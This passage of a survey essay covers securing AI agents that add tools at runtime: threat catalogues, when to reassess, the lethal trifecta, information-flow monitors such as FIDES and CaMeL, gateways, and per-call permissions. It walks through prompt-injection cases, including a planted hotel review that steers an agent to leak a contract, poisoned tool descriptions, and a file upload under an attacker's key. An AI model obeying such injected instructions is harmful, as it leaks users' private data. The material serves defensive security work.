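Other catalogues have the opposite weakness. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that carried out attacks and released their code, prompts or data. Those 22 mostly attacked single agents through prompts, memory or tools. The wider literature also describes threats that persist over long periods or spread through complex groups of agents, but these had been tested much less. An assessor who works through a long catalogue may therefore spend much of their time on threats whose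 likelihood nobody has measured.

In a companion project, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, automate the watch for new threats. Their program collects news, research papers and vulnerability reports, and a language model matches each one to the 38 categories. It then computes a base score

*R* = 0.35(*L*/7) + 0.30*S* + 0.20*I* + 0.15*D*,

where *L* is severity on a seven-level scale, *S* the attack's success rate, *I* how long its effects last and *D* how easy it is to carry out, the last three as numbers up to 1. The program multiplies *R* by 1.2 if the attack works through what the model reads, and by other factors for chained or hard-to-observe attacks, then scales the result to ten. A score of 9 or more counts as critical, so an attack through the model's reading gets there once *R* reaches 0.75.

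A team could use such a score to decide which news justifies reopening a threat model. But the weights are defaults that an organisation can change, and they aren't based on data about real losses. Shen and colleagues checked the whole pipeline against only one known incident, which is too little to show how many relevant threats it would miss.

### What to record, and when the report expires

Anyone who wants to compare next month's agent with today's needs more than a list of findings. For the staff assistant, the record should contain at least:

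- a dated inventory of tools, with each server's address and operator, the full text of each description and input format, and a hash of both;
- the account used to take the inventory, since another user's credentials may bring up other tools;
- the versions of the model, the agent's software, its standing instructions and the protocol;
- every data source the tools can read, and who can write to it;
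- the assumptions behind each finding, with a way to check each one;
- the tests, with their inputs, the number of runs and the results;
- the version of the threat catalogue, and the name of whoever accepted each remaining risk.

The full text matters because a hash can show that a description has changed but not its earlier wording. The number of runs matters because an attack may fail nine times against a language model and succeed on the tenth.

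The report should also state when it stops applying. The staff assistant's report could expire if a tool, description, input format or server address no longer matches the inventory, if anyone outside the company gains a way to put text into the document store, if the company changes the model or the agent's software, and in any case after 90 days. The 90-day limit is arbitrary, but the report needs some limit because the supplier of the remote calendar can change its code without triggering any of the other conditions. If the report links each finding to its assumptions, some findings can expire while others still apply. After the folder of PDFs appears, the company can't rely on the finding about what the model reads, but the check of the search permissions still holds.

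Tarandach tells developers that a "bad" threat model is better than none. That is probably right for a team learning to think about security, but less clearly so for a manager who approves an agent based on a report, because an outdated report can give her confidence she wouldn't have had without one. Adding an expiry condition to the report addresses this problem with little extra work.

### What the rules count as a change

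Several laws and standards already specify when a changed system needs a new assessment. They were not written with agents in mind, so applying them to a new tool takes some interpretation.

The EU AI Act (2024) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. A provider might try to have new tools treated as planned changes by describing in advance which kinds the agent may add, but a regulator probably wouldn't accept a plan as loose as "any tool in this registry". A company that substantially modifies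 somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so an employee who connects a tool to such a system could in principle create legal obligations for the employer. The staff assistant is unlikely to be high-risk, and if it isn't, these rules don't apply to it.

The US rules for federal systems are closer to the second view. Under the *Risk Management Framework* (2018) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a senior official authorises each system. With "ongoing authorization", the official reviews that decision at set intervals and in response to events. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new application and a change to the services a system uses. The travel server would fit either description.

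In rules issued in 2025, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, sorted significant changes by their effect. Providers report "adaptive" changes after making them, but have to announce "transformative" ones beforehand. One example of a transformative change is a new AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as by integrating an outside service. This is the closest example in these texts to the travel server. But the duty falls on the company that sells the cloud service, which may never learn that a customer's employee has connected something to the service.

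PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, lists events that an organisation must consider as possible significant changes. In version 4.0.1 (2024), these include new software in the environment that handles card data, any change in how that data flows, and any change of outside supplier. A significant change triggers new vulnerability scans and penetration tests. This is reasonable for a payment system that changes a few times a year, but an organisation could hardly commission a penetration test each time an agent found a tool.

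These definitions don't explicitly include tools that an agent adds by itself. They are broad enough to cover such a tool if its effects are serious, but they are written for changes that an organisation decides on and can evaluate. Medical device regulation offers a possible solution. Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and the regulator approves the plan along with the device. An organisation could write a similar plan for an agent and approve, say, any tool that only reads public weather data and passes a fixed set of tests. It would then need a reliable way to check that a tool is of the approved kind.

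### Can software do the reassessing?

The best evidence so far on automation comes from Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*. Their program determines what each tool can do from the agent's source code, ignoring the tool's description. It relies mainly on static analysis, which examines code without running it and traces how data moves between tools. A language model answers only the questions that depend on meaning, such as whether a check controls access rights, and it can't override facts established by the static analysis. The program produces a graph that a team can search for dangerous routes, such as one from a stored password to an outside server.

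To test ACaM, the researchers hand-labelled 19 properties of each tool and other component in 24 agents. Ten were real agents from public code repositories, and 14 were copies of these with hidden leaks added. ACaM scored 98.3% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed capabilities and false alarms. Language models working alone scored 81.4%, even though the researchers picked the best of twelve set-ups for each agent. ACaM scored 0.980 out of 1 for reconstructing the added leaks, and the better of the two language models scored 0.903. The models usually identified the secret and where it leaked out, but they got the route wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM.

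This gives some support to Tarandach, who told his students in 2025 that language models are not good at threat modeling, although he has built a chatbot to help people with it. The test is limited because the same researchers built the program, planted the leaks and labelled the answers, and because the 24 agents were derived from ten and so are not 24 independent cases. Better evidence comes from the 43 unmodified agents the researchers analysed afterwards. They confirmed by hand that all 123 of the most severe paths ACaM reported exist in the code, and wrote working attacks for ten of the critical and high-severity findings.

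An ACaM analysis took 57 seconds and cost $0.77 on average, so a team could afford to run it after every change. The 43 agents had 1,692 paths for prompt injection in total, about 39 each, so the team would want to see only the differences from the previous run. The larger difficulty is that ACaM needs Python source code. It could analyse the staff assistant's document search and folder writer if they are local Python programs, but not the remote calendar or the travel server, which can most easily change without notice.

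Other programs have less evidence behind them. TITO, the open-source scanner that Leath and Huang describe, checks an agent's code each time a developer proposes a change, and can limit its report to the threats that the change adds. On a sample agent with five tools, it took about three seconds to find 169 data flows and nine threats. Leath and Huang don't report how many threats it missed or how many of the nine were real. Because TITO reads code in a repository, it would miss a server that an employee connects to a running agent. In February 2026, an alert for changes in the agent's registered tools was still a planned feature.

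In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on about 1,200 synthetic records to list threats from an architecture diagram. They set aside a sixth of the records for testing, but they report only training curves and sample outputs, not accuracy. This approach also depends on somebody redrawing the diagram after each change, and with agents that is often the step that fails.

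### When changes outrun the analysis

Tarandach reports that some product teams found continuous threat modeling "still too heavy", even though they were assessing changes they had planned themselves. With agents, outside suppliers decide when many of the changes happen. Suppose changes arrive at random, averaging λ a day, and one reviewer takes *t* days to review each. The reviewer is busy for a fraction λ*t* of the time, and the threat model is up to date only for the remaining 1 − λ*t*. At one change a day and half a day per review, it is out of date half the time. If λ*t* is greater than 1, the backlog grows without limit.

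An automated analysis that takes 57 seconds per change could handle 100 changes a day in about 95 minutes, keeping the threat model current about 93% of the time. This excludes retesting, which takes many runs because an agent's behaviour varies from one run to the next. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, released records of 10,796 runs from a case study of a single NVIDIA research assistant. A team that retests only the affected findings would need far fewer runs, but still more than a person could supervise several times a day.

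Fast reassessment also doesn't settle what the agent may do in the meantime. If the client blocks a changed tool until the reassessment is finished, the threat model stays accurate, and the organisation has in effect adopted the first view with faster approval. If the agent may use the tool at once, a harmful one can act before anybody has reviewed it, and the company can't recall a document that has already been sent out. A sensible compromise is to block any change that puts a main finding in doubt and allow the rest pending review. Classifying changes in step 3 then becomes a security decision, and an attacker will try to make a dangerous change look trivial.

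For an agent that finds its own tools, even a minute between inventory comparisons can be too long. The agent booking the trip to Berlin could finish using its downloaded library before the next comparison. A remote server can also change its behaviour between two calls without altering the inventory. Regular retesting might catch the change later, unless the server recognises the tests and behaves well while they run.

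## Third view: limit information flow so that any tool may be added

Pinning and reassessment both require someone to examine each tool. On the third view, the assessor instead sorts tools into classes by what they can do with information, and enforces a rule that applies to every tool in a class, including tools not yet written.

This approach is appealing partly because it makes review manageable. Nobody can review every possible set of tools, but if three yes-or-no properties capture what matters about a tool, there are only eight classes, few enough for a person to think through in an afternoon.

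This view also avoids a weakness of reviewing tools in advance. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mail skill whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. One version's written instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while another's tell it to copy a password out of its context, but both versions have the same code and interface. Li and colleagues prove that if a review method gives a safe version and a leaking version the same verdict, a reviewer who relies on it can't soundly exempt either from checks on what it sends. A check at the moment of sending can also use the message itself.

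### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the simplest version of this view. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in a web page, so an attacker who controls the page can make an agent with all three fetch private data and send it to him.

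Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers had shown this attack, from ChatGPT to Slack. The vendors mostly fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do that when a user combines one supplier's mail tool with another's web tool, as MCP encourages people to do. A single server can also be enough for the attack. GitHub's MCP server could read both private repositories and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could publish what it found in a pull request.

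Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a limit. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't restart with an empty context, it needs human supervision or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's version because it includes deleting a file as well as sending one.

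In his November 2025 post *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that combining A and C is unsafe even without private data, because an attacker can still make the agent change things. He added that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. His objection seems right. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to principles such as least privilege, so it works better as a minimum requirement than as proof that an agent is safe.

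### Labelling the staff assistant

With Willison's three properties, the labels for the running example look like this:

| Tools | Return text outsiders can write | Read private data | Send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | no | yes | no |
| Calendar | no | no | no |
| Folder writer | no | no | no |
| These three together | no | yes | no |
| Travel server | yes | no | yes |
| All four together | yes | yes | yes |

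A session has a property if any of its tools has it. Writing *p*(*t*) for a tool's row, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the row for a set of tools is

*p*(*t*₁) ∨ *p*(*t*₂) ∨ … ∨ *p*(*t*ₙ),

where ∨ means "or", applied column by column. The original assistant comes to 010. Adding the travel server gives 010 ∨ 101 = 111, the one forbidden value out of eight. The client can then refuse the server, ask a person to approve each outgoing request, or open the server in a separate session that has no document search.

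The calculation assumes that any tool's output may influence any later call. This is pessimistic, but it lets one line cover every pair of tools and every longer chain, including the route that starts and ends at the travel server.

It also catches changes that look harmless one at a time. Adding a field for outside guests to the calendar moves the original assistant from 010 to 011, and adding supplier PDFs to the document store moves it from 010 to 110. Either change alone is acceptable, but together they produce 111, even though the assistant still has only its original three tools.

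Under Meta's wider property C, the assistant starts with two properties because the calendar and the folder writer both change state. Adding the PDFs is enough to bring it to three. This reading is more cautious and arguably better, since a planted PDF could make the assistant send false invitations to the whole staff.

### Labels on the data

The simple rule is crude because it counts what the tools could do and ignores what the agent has read. A mail tool alone can usually read private messages, return text written by outsiders and send replies, so a client that applied the rule strictly would put every mail assistant under supervision. The problem is probably growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which the share of tool usage involving tools that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between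 November 2024 and February 2026.

Meta relaxes its restrictions somewhat by letting an agent switch capabilities once during a session. For example, the agent may browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. Information-flow control generalises this by labelling each piece of data and blocking calls that would send the data where its labels forbid. The idea goes back to Dorothy Denning in the 1970s, and Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

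In their scheme, a label can have two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When the model reads several items, its context takes the most restrictive combination. One untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted, and the permitted readers are only those who may read every item:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ.

A program outside the model, usually called a monitor, checks each call before it runs. It mainly enforces two policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow". A trusted action requires that no untrusted data influenced the call, and a permitted flow requires that every recipient is allowed to read the data. A company can require both, or let a call to a tool that sends data run if it meets either one.

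Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant, now connected to the travel server, for a hotel in Berlin.

1. The request is trusted and contains nothing secret, so the context starts as (trusted, anyone).
2. The assistant reads the hotel reviews. The context becomes (untrusted, anyone).
3. One review tells the model to look up a contract, and the model obeys. Only the purchasing team may read the contract, so the context becomes (untrusted, purchasing team).
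4. The review then tells the model to paste the contract into the special-requests box. The travel company isn't on the purchasing team, and the context is untrusted, so the call fails both policies.

The monitor stops the theft even though nobody has examined the travel server or noticed the planted review. An honest booking made straight after step 2 reveals nothing secret, so it passes as a permitted flow. But if the company requires a trusted context for spending money, the same labels make the monitor stop the booking until a person approves it, because outsiders wrote the reviews that helped the model choose.

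### When a new tool can't break the rule

Costa and colleagues write their agent's main loop with the tool set as a parameter, so their security argument doesn't depend on which tools are in it. Roughly, each new item either leaves the context's label unchanged or makes it more restrictive, and every call has to pass the same check. A new tool gives the model more calls to propose but doesn't relax the policy on any of them. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) show that with |*U*| possible readers and |*T*| levels of trust, a session's label can tighten at most |*U*| + |*T*| − 1 times.

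For this to hold with a tool that nobody has seen before, several conditions have to be true:

- Every call and every result passes through the monitor, and the tool has no other way to reach the company's data or systems.
- The label on each result is at least as restrictive as the truth.
- The tool's policy covers everyone who could receive the data and every effect the call could have.
- Labels stay with data that a tool stores. If the folder writer saves a hotel review where the document search expects employees' text, the review comes back as trusted.
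- The text that introduces the tool to the model carries a label that fits whoever wrote it.

The monitor also has to account for the data a call will read. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool called `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in one step. A monitor that checks only the context before the call finds nothing secret and allows the call. Their monitor first adds the ledger's label to the context's label, then checks the recipient against the combined label.

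Even when all the conditions are met, the property that Costa and colleagues prove, called explicit secrecy, covers only data that passes directly from a secret source to a public place. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. For example, if the assistant books a hotel only when a contract shows that a deal has closed, the hotel learns from the booking that the deal has closed. A stricter property would prevent this, but it would more or less forbid the agent from calling any publicly visible tool after reading something secret.

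### CaMeL and FIDES

A single untrusted email causes the whole context to be labeled untrusted, and the monitor then blocks most useful actions. The two best-known designs from 2025 keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions, an idea Willison proposed in 2023.

CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts facts from untrusted text and can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call and these records to a policy function, which returns "allow" or "deny". An instruction hidden in an email can make the second model extract a false address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

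Because CaMeL writes the plan before it reads any data, the plan can't include a tool that the agent discovers partway through a task. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, decides each step as it goes, so it seems better suited to agents that add tools at runtime. When a result would tighten the context's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or send an isolated model a narrow question about it. If a user wants the agent to schedule any meeting requested by email, the isolated model first checks whether an email requests one, and the planner receives only a yes or no. An attacker who controls the email then has one bit of influence over the plan, but may still corrupt the meeting's details, which also come from the email.

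Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks and a set of planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an undefended agent fell for 152 attacks. With its policies switched on, FIDES fell for none, by the researchers' own count after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. It paid for this in completed tasks:

| Tasks completed without attacks (%) | No defence | Policies, ordinary planner | FIDES with policies |
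|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables restored much of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most calls and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

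Estimates differ on how much systems like CaMeL reduce task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Kolluri and colleagues estimate a loss of up to 30% for systems of this kind.

### What the 2026 systems cost

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that these comparisons are unfair. They say flow control should be compared with having a person approve each consequential action, because an undefended agent shouldn't take such actions on its own. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their new system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

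Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid forbidden steps. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions, but that one approval then matters more. The measurements assume that people spot the attacks they are shown, but Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them.

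APPA limits the damage from untrusted text by having disposable copies of the agent read it. A copy could read the hotel reviews and return only a hotel number and a price in a fixed format. The software then discards the copy, so the reviews never enter the main context. The copy might still pick an overpriced hotel, so the company has to decide whether to trust the values. On Bench-Corp, a suite of 20 office scenarios, APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks and no attacks succeeded. Agents with open policies completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30% to 39.5% of attacks on them succeeded. Without the disposable copies, APPA's completion rate with GPT-5.6 Luna dropped to 56.5%. On the public benchmark AgentThreatBench, APPA stopped every attack but completed only 64% to 77% of tasks.

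Li and colleagues re-ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with 2026 models and compared it with PACE, their own system. PACE tracks the origin of data but also checks each call against what the user's request authorised. Each cell gives the tasks completed and then the success rate of the most effective type of attack:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 62.6% / 48.0% | 35.1% / 0.3% | 59.7% / 0% |
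| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.7% / 99.8% | 60.0% / 28.1% | 75.3% / 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.8% / 100% | 57.0% / 36.1% | 72.1% / 8.1% |

On AgentDyn, another benchmark, CaMeL completed no tasks with two of the models and 3.75% of tasks with the third, probably because it has to settle on its plan too early.

PACE appears to reduce task completion very little here, but flow control isn't the reason. In a separate test on 1,167 cases with the Qwen model, Li and colleagues tested its parts separately. Tracking influence alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 64.6% of tasks. PACE's full mathematical guarantee covers a strict configuration, but the good results came from a looser one that can let a blocked call through after all.

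The two teams also disagree about AgentDojo. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out because, they write, frontier models already resist its attacks without any defence. Li and colleagues report that the worst type of attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time on two of the same models. Their set-ups must differ in some important way, which is a reason not to rely on any single AgentDojo figure.

### Who writes the labels

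All of this depends on correct labels, and the easiest source of labels is the tool's author. Since March 2025, MCP has let servers describe their tools with four optional hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with an "open world" of outside parties. None of them indicates whether a tool reads private data. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) listed five open proposals for new hints, including one on trust and sensitivity from staff at GitHub and OpenAI.

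The post acknowledges that the hints guarantee little. A server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files, so clients must not rely on the label unless they trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what a client could do with a flag it can't trust. The best answer may be to accept an untrusted hint only when it warns of danger. A client loses little by treating a tool as destructive when it is labeled that way, but it shouldn't skip a check because an unknown server labels a tool safe.

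Tools' descriptions don't always match their code, even when the developers are honest, so *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) urges developers to disclose external data flows and changes to stored data. If a description leaves out either, a label based on that description will too.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), an audit of tools that can do destructive things, suggests that programs that label tools automatically aren't reliable enough either. Human annotators found 319 such tools in 40 code repositories, but the audit's automatic extractor flagged only 54 of them. It missed many because developers had registered them through unusual wrappers or generated them from tables. The audit also estimates that about nine in ten destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server, so if a client mislabels one, the server usually won't require confirmation.

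The monitor should treat everything an unlabelled tool returns as untrusted and possibly secret, and everything sent to the tool as public. MCP's defaults are similarly cautious and treat an unmarked tool as destructive and open to the outside world, but not all clients respect these defaults. APPA is a little more flexible. It marks unlabelled results "unknown", lets the agent work with them, and requires a label only when they would affect a sensitive call. If nobody has registered a way to supply one, the call fails.

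With a default like this, the employee can connect the travel server without asking anyone, but the assistant can do little with it unsupervised. Supporters can fairly say that this is the right result for an unknown tool, and that answering three yes-or-no questions is quicker than a full review. But somebody has to know what the tool does before answering "no" to "does it send data out?", and finding out can take as much work as the reviews this view was supposed to replace.

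Policies can be wrong even when experts write them. Li and colleagues also ran FIDES on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, and found that attacks succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence (40.5% against 19.0% with the Qwen model). Kolluri and colleagues found no successful attacks on WASP with Prudentia, which uses the same enforcement code as FIDES. The results probably differ because the labels, policies or integration differed. A company that sets up such a system itself may get either result.

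### Descriptions and code outside the labelled channel

FIDES and Prudentia both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable for a company that chooses its own tools, but it fails once anyone can add one. In the NSA's example, a server swapped its description after installation. The client was also connected to a trusted WhatsApp server, and the malicious description alone made the client leak the user's WhatsApp messages.

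Flow control can be extended to tool descriptions. The loop that Costa and colleagues define includes a label for them, but FIDES always sets it to trusted. If the company marks a stranger's description as untrusted, the context is untrusted before the agent has done anything, and the monitor blocks every action that requires a trusted context. A workable compromise might be for the planner to read only descriptions that the company wrote, while an isolated model reads the strangers' descriptions and picks from a fixed list. PACE handles the problem by taking authority only from the user's request. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, it cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna from 86.9% to 2.7%, with almost no increase in refused requests.

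Tool code that bypasses the monitor is a harder problem. Suppose the employee installs a currency converter that runs on her own computer. The agent sends it an amount and gets back another amount, both correctly labelled. But the converter's code, running with her permissions, also reads her saved passwords and uploads them. Neither action passes through a labelled channel, so the monitor can't block them. Kolluri and colleagues assume that tool code is trustworthy, and Li and colleagues exclude calls that a tool makes internally. Defenders of the view generally accept that local code also needs a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on the computer, but they add that a sandbox can't replace the labels. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

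This view suits remote tools much better than local packages, for which pinning is a better fit. A travel server on somebody else's machine can't read the employee's disk, and it receives only what the agent sends. The company can label the operator as a recipient of every request and the author of every reply, and those labels stay correct even if the operator rewrites the code. The labels aren't enough if the employee also gives the server a login to her mailbox, because it can then read her mail without going through the agent.

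## Fourth view: confine and authorise every call

The currency converter and the travel server with a mailbox login can both bypass the labels. But the converter still has to request the password file and a network connection from the operating system, and the travel server has to present its login to the mail service. The fourth view puts the defences at points like these. Every tool has to act by answering a call, running as a process, opening a connection or presenting a credential. If a team assesses those few points well, its findings should also hold for tools that nobody has written yet.

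The assessor's question is also easier, because she only needs to know what a tool could reach if it were harmful, not whether it is harmful. The organisation owns the points, so no supplier can change them overnight.

### How few the points are

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tested a similar claim in *guardscope*. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool server, a command in a new process, or a scheduled job. None of the paths is specific to a particular tool, so a new tool doesn't lengthen the list, though a new kind of agent software might.

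No single control covers all 15 paths. By their analysis, a gateway (a program that sits between the agent and its tool servers) checks one path in its simplest form and three if local tool servers also go through it. The agent's own permission system checks five. A control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could check 13, but it can detect only events such as "this process opened that file", not which tool or request caused them.

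They then ran a fixed list of 15 actions under each arrangement, with a separate sensor recording what happened. A permission system combined with a gateway checked all seven tool calls but missed the other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and direct network connections. The kernel control missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the other eight actions. Together, the two would have checked 14 of the 15. The actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, and "checked" means only that the control had a chance to decide, not that it decided well. Still, it seems about right to claim that the points are few and stable but that a team needs several of them at once.

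### A gateway that shortens the tool list

The first control acts before the model chooses a tool. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) implements a gateway that tags each tool with an area, such as payments or analytics, and gives each agent a signed token that states its role. When an agent asks for its tools, the gateway returns only those its role allows. It checks again when a call arrives, so an agent that learns a hidden tool's name from a planted instruction still can't use that tool.

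Uppala tested three small models on 200 tasks that tempted them to use a forbidden tool. In one, a supposed chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. With every tool visible and no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, the three models still did so in 4.0%, 11.5% and 37.0% of tasks. With the gateway, the rate was zero by design, because the gateway hides forbidden tools from the model. Newer models would probably obey the prompt more often, but an assessor can rely on the gateway's result whichever model the company uses next.

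On one machine, the gateway added about 1.5 milliseconds to a typical request for the tool list. With the gateway, Llama 3.1 8B completed 82.1% of harmless tasks, up from 73.6%, but Qwen 2.5 7B completed only 48.6%, down from 59.3%. The design assumes that nobody has tampered with the registry or its tool descriptions, which is a strong assumption to make about a newly added tool.

For gateways that companies actually use, the best measurements come from Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GatewayBench*, who compared seven of them on tasks that include travel booking. Four of the gateways show the model every tool at once. The other three show it only a few search functions, with which it looks up tools as it needs them. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and no irrelevant tools, the averages were:

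| | All tools shown | Tools found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| Attacks through tools or their data that succeeded | 47.2% | 30.9% |
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 30.1 s |

Once the researchers added 1,500 irrelevant tools, search became the faster method, taking 38.7 seconds compared with 64.1. With the weaker GPT-5.1, search was not worth using, because completed tasks fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. Each figure comes from a single run.

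Almost all of the security gain came from stopping attacks planted in the tools themselves. The two kinds of gateway did about equally well against attacks planted in what the tools return, such as a hotel review. A gateway controls which tools the model reads about, but a permitted tool can still return any content.

### Permission at each call

Many systems decide at start-up what an agent may do, then reuse that decision. ASD's ACSC and its Five Eyes partners warn that an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In their scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company, doesn't review its privileges properly, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. Because the agent still uses its stored permissions, the attacker can use account-management functions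 that should have needed a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches those too.

The agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that approves or denies every request. Checking every call helps only if the decision uses facts that don't exist until the call is made, such as which ticket the agent is working on and whose account it would change. If the service checks only whether the agent may manage accounts, it will approve every call, just as it did at start-up.

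Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, show how to use those facts. Their program, ConLeash, describes each call by four things:

φ = (where it reads, where it sends, how sensitive the data is, what effects it has).

A call runs without a prompt if φ ⊑ φ′ for some boundary φ′ that the user has already approved, meaning that φ is no wider than φ′ in any of the four respects. Suppose a user has approved searches in `/project/sales/`. An ordinary "always allow" setting would also permit a later search of `/home/`, because the tool is the same, but ConLeash prompts the user again. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval overrides.

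On 984 recorded sequences of calls from 13 real servers, ConLeash passed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond what the user had approved, adding 8.2 milliseconds per step. On 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. The researchers exclude malicious servers, which is reasonable because ConLeash can check what the agent asks for but not what a dishonest server does with the request.

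### Credentials that expire

Per-call checks lose much of their value if the tool holds a password that works without those checks. The NSA reports that GitHub's MCP server could leak private code partly because users had given it blanket access to their repositories. It adds that MCP's access tokens work for anyone who holds them and that the core specification didn't require the tokens to expire.

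The remedy is a credential that covers one job and lapses when the job ends. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise this generally, and for high-impact actions they want the system to issue the credential only at the moment of use. Where one agent delegates to another, the same principle limits what the second can do. If *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ are the permissions of each party in the chain, the last one should hold at most

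*C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ.

But the service being called has to offer credentials this narrow. If a mail provider offers only "read the whole mailbox", the company can shorten how long the credential lasts but can't limit which messages it exposes.

### Isolation, outgoing traffic and logs

Process isolation keeps the currency converter from finding saved passwords. Errico and colleagues propose running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine, with a read-only file system except for named folders, limits on memory and processing, and no access to the host computer's credentials or environment variables (settings where developers often keep passwords). The NSA also recommends using operating system controls such as seccomp, which limits which requests a program can make to the Linux kernel, and AppArmor, which limits which files it can open.

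An outgoing proxy is a program that all traffic to the outside must pass through. The NSA advises listing specific addresses and access methods, not just whole sites. A case from January 2026 shows why. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could reach only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that researchers at Prompt Armor planted an instruction that made the agent upload the user's files to Anthropic's file service under the attacker's account key, where the attacker could collect them. If the agent had no legitimate use for the upload address, blocking it would have stopped this. Otherwise, the proxy would have had to decrypt the traffic and check whose key it carried.

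Logging comes last because it usually helps after the harm is done. The NSA wants a record of every call, with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. It finds that many MCP implementations record very little or nothing. The Five Eyes guidance says agents should have no write access to the logs, since a hijacked agent could use it to remove the evidence.

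### One decision for all the controls

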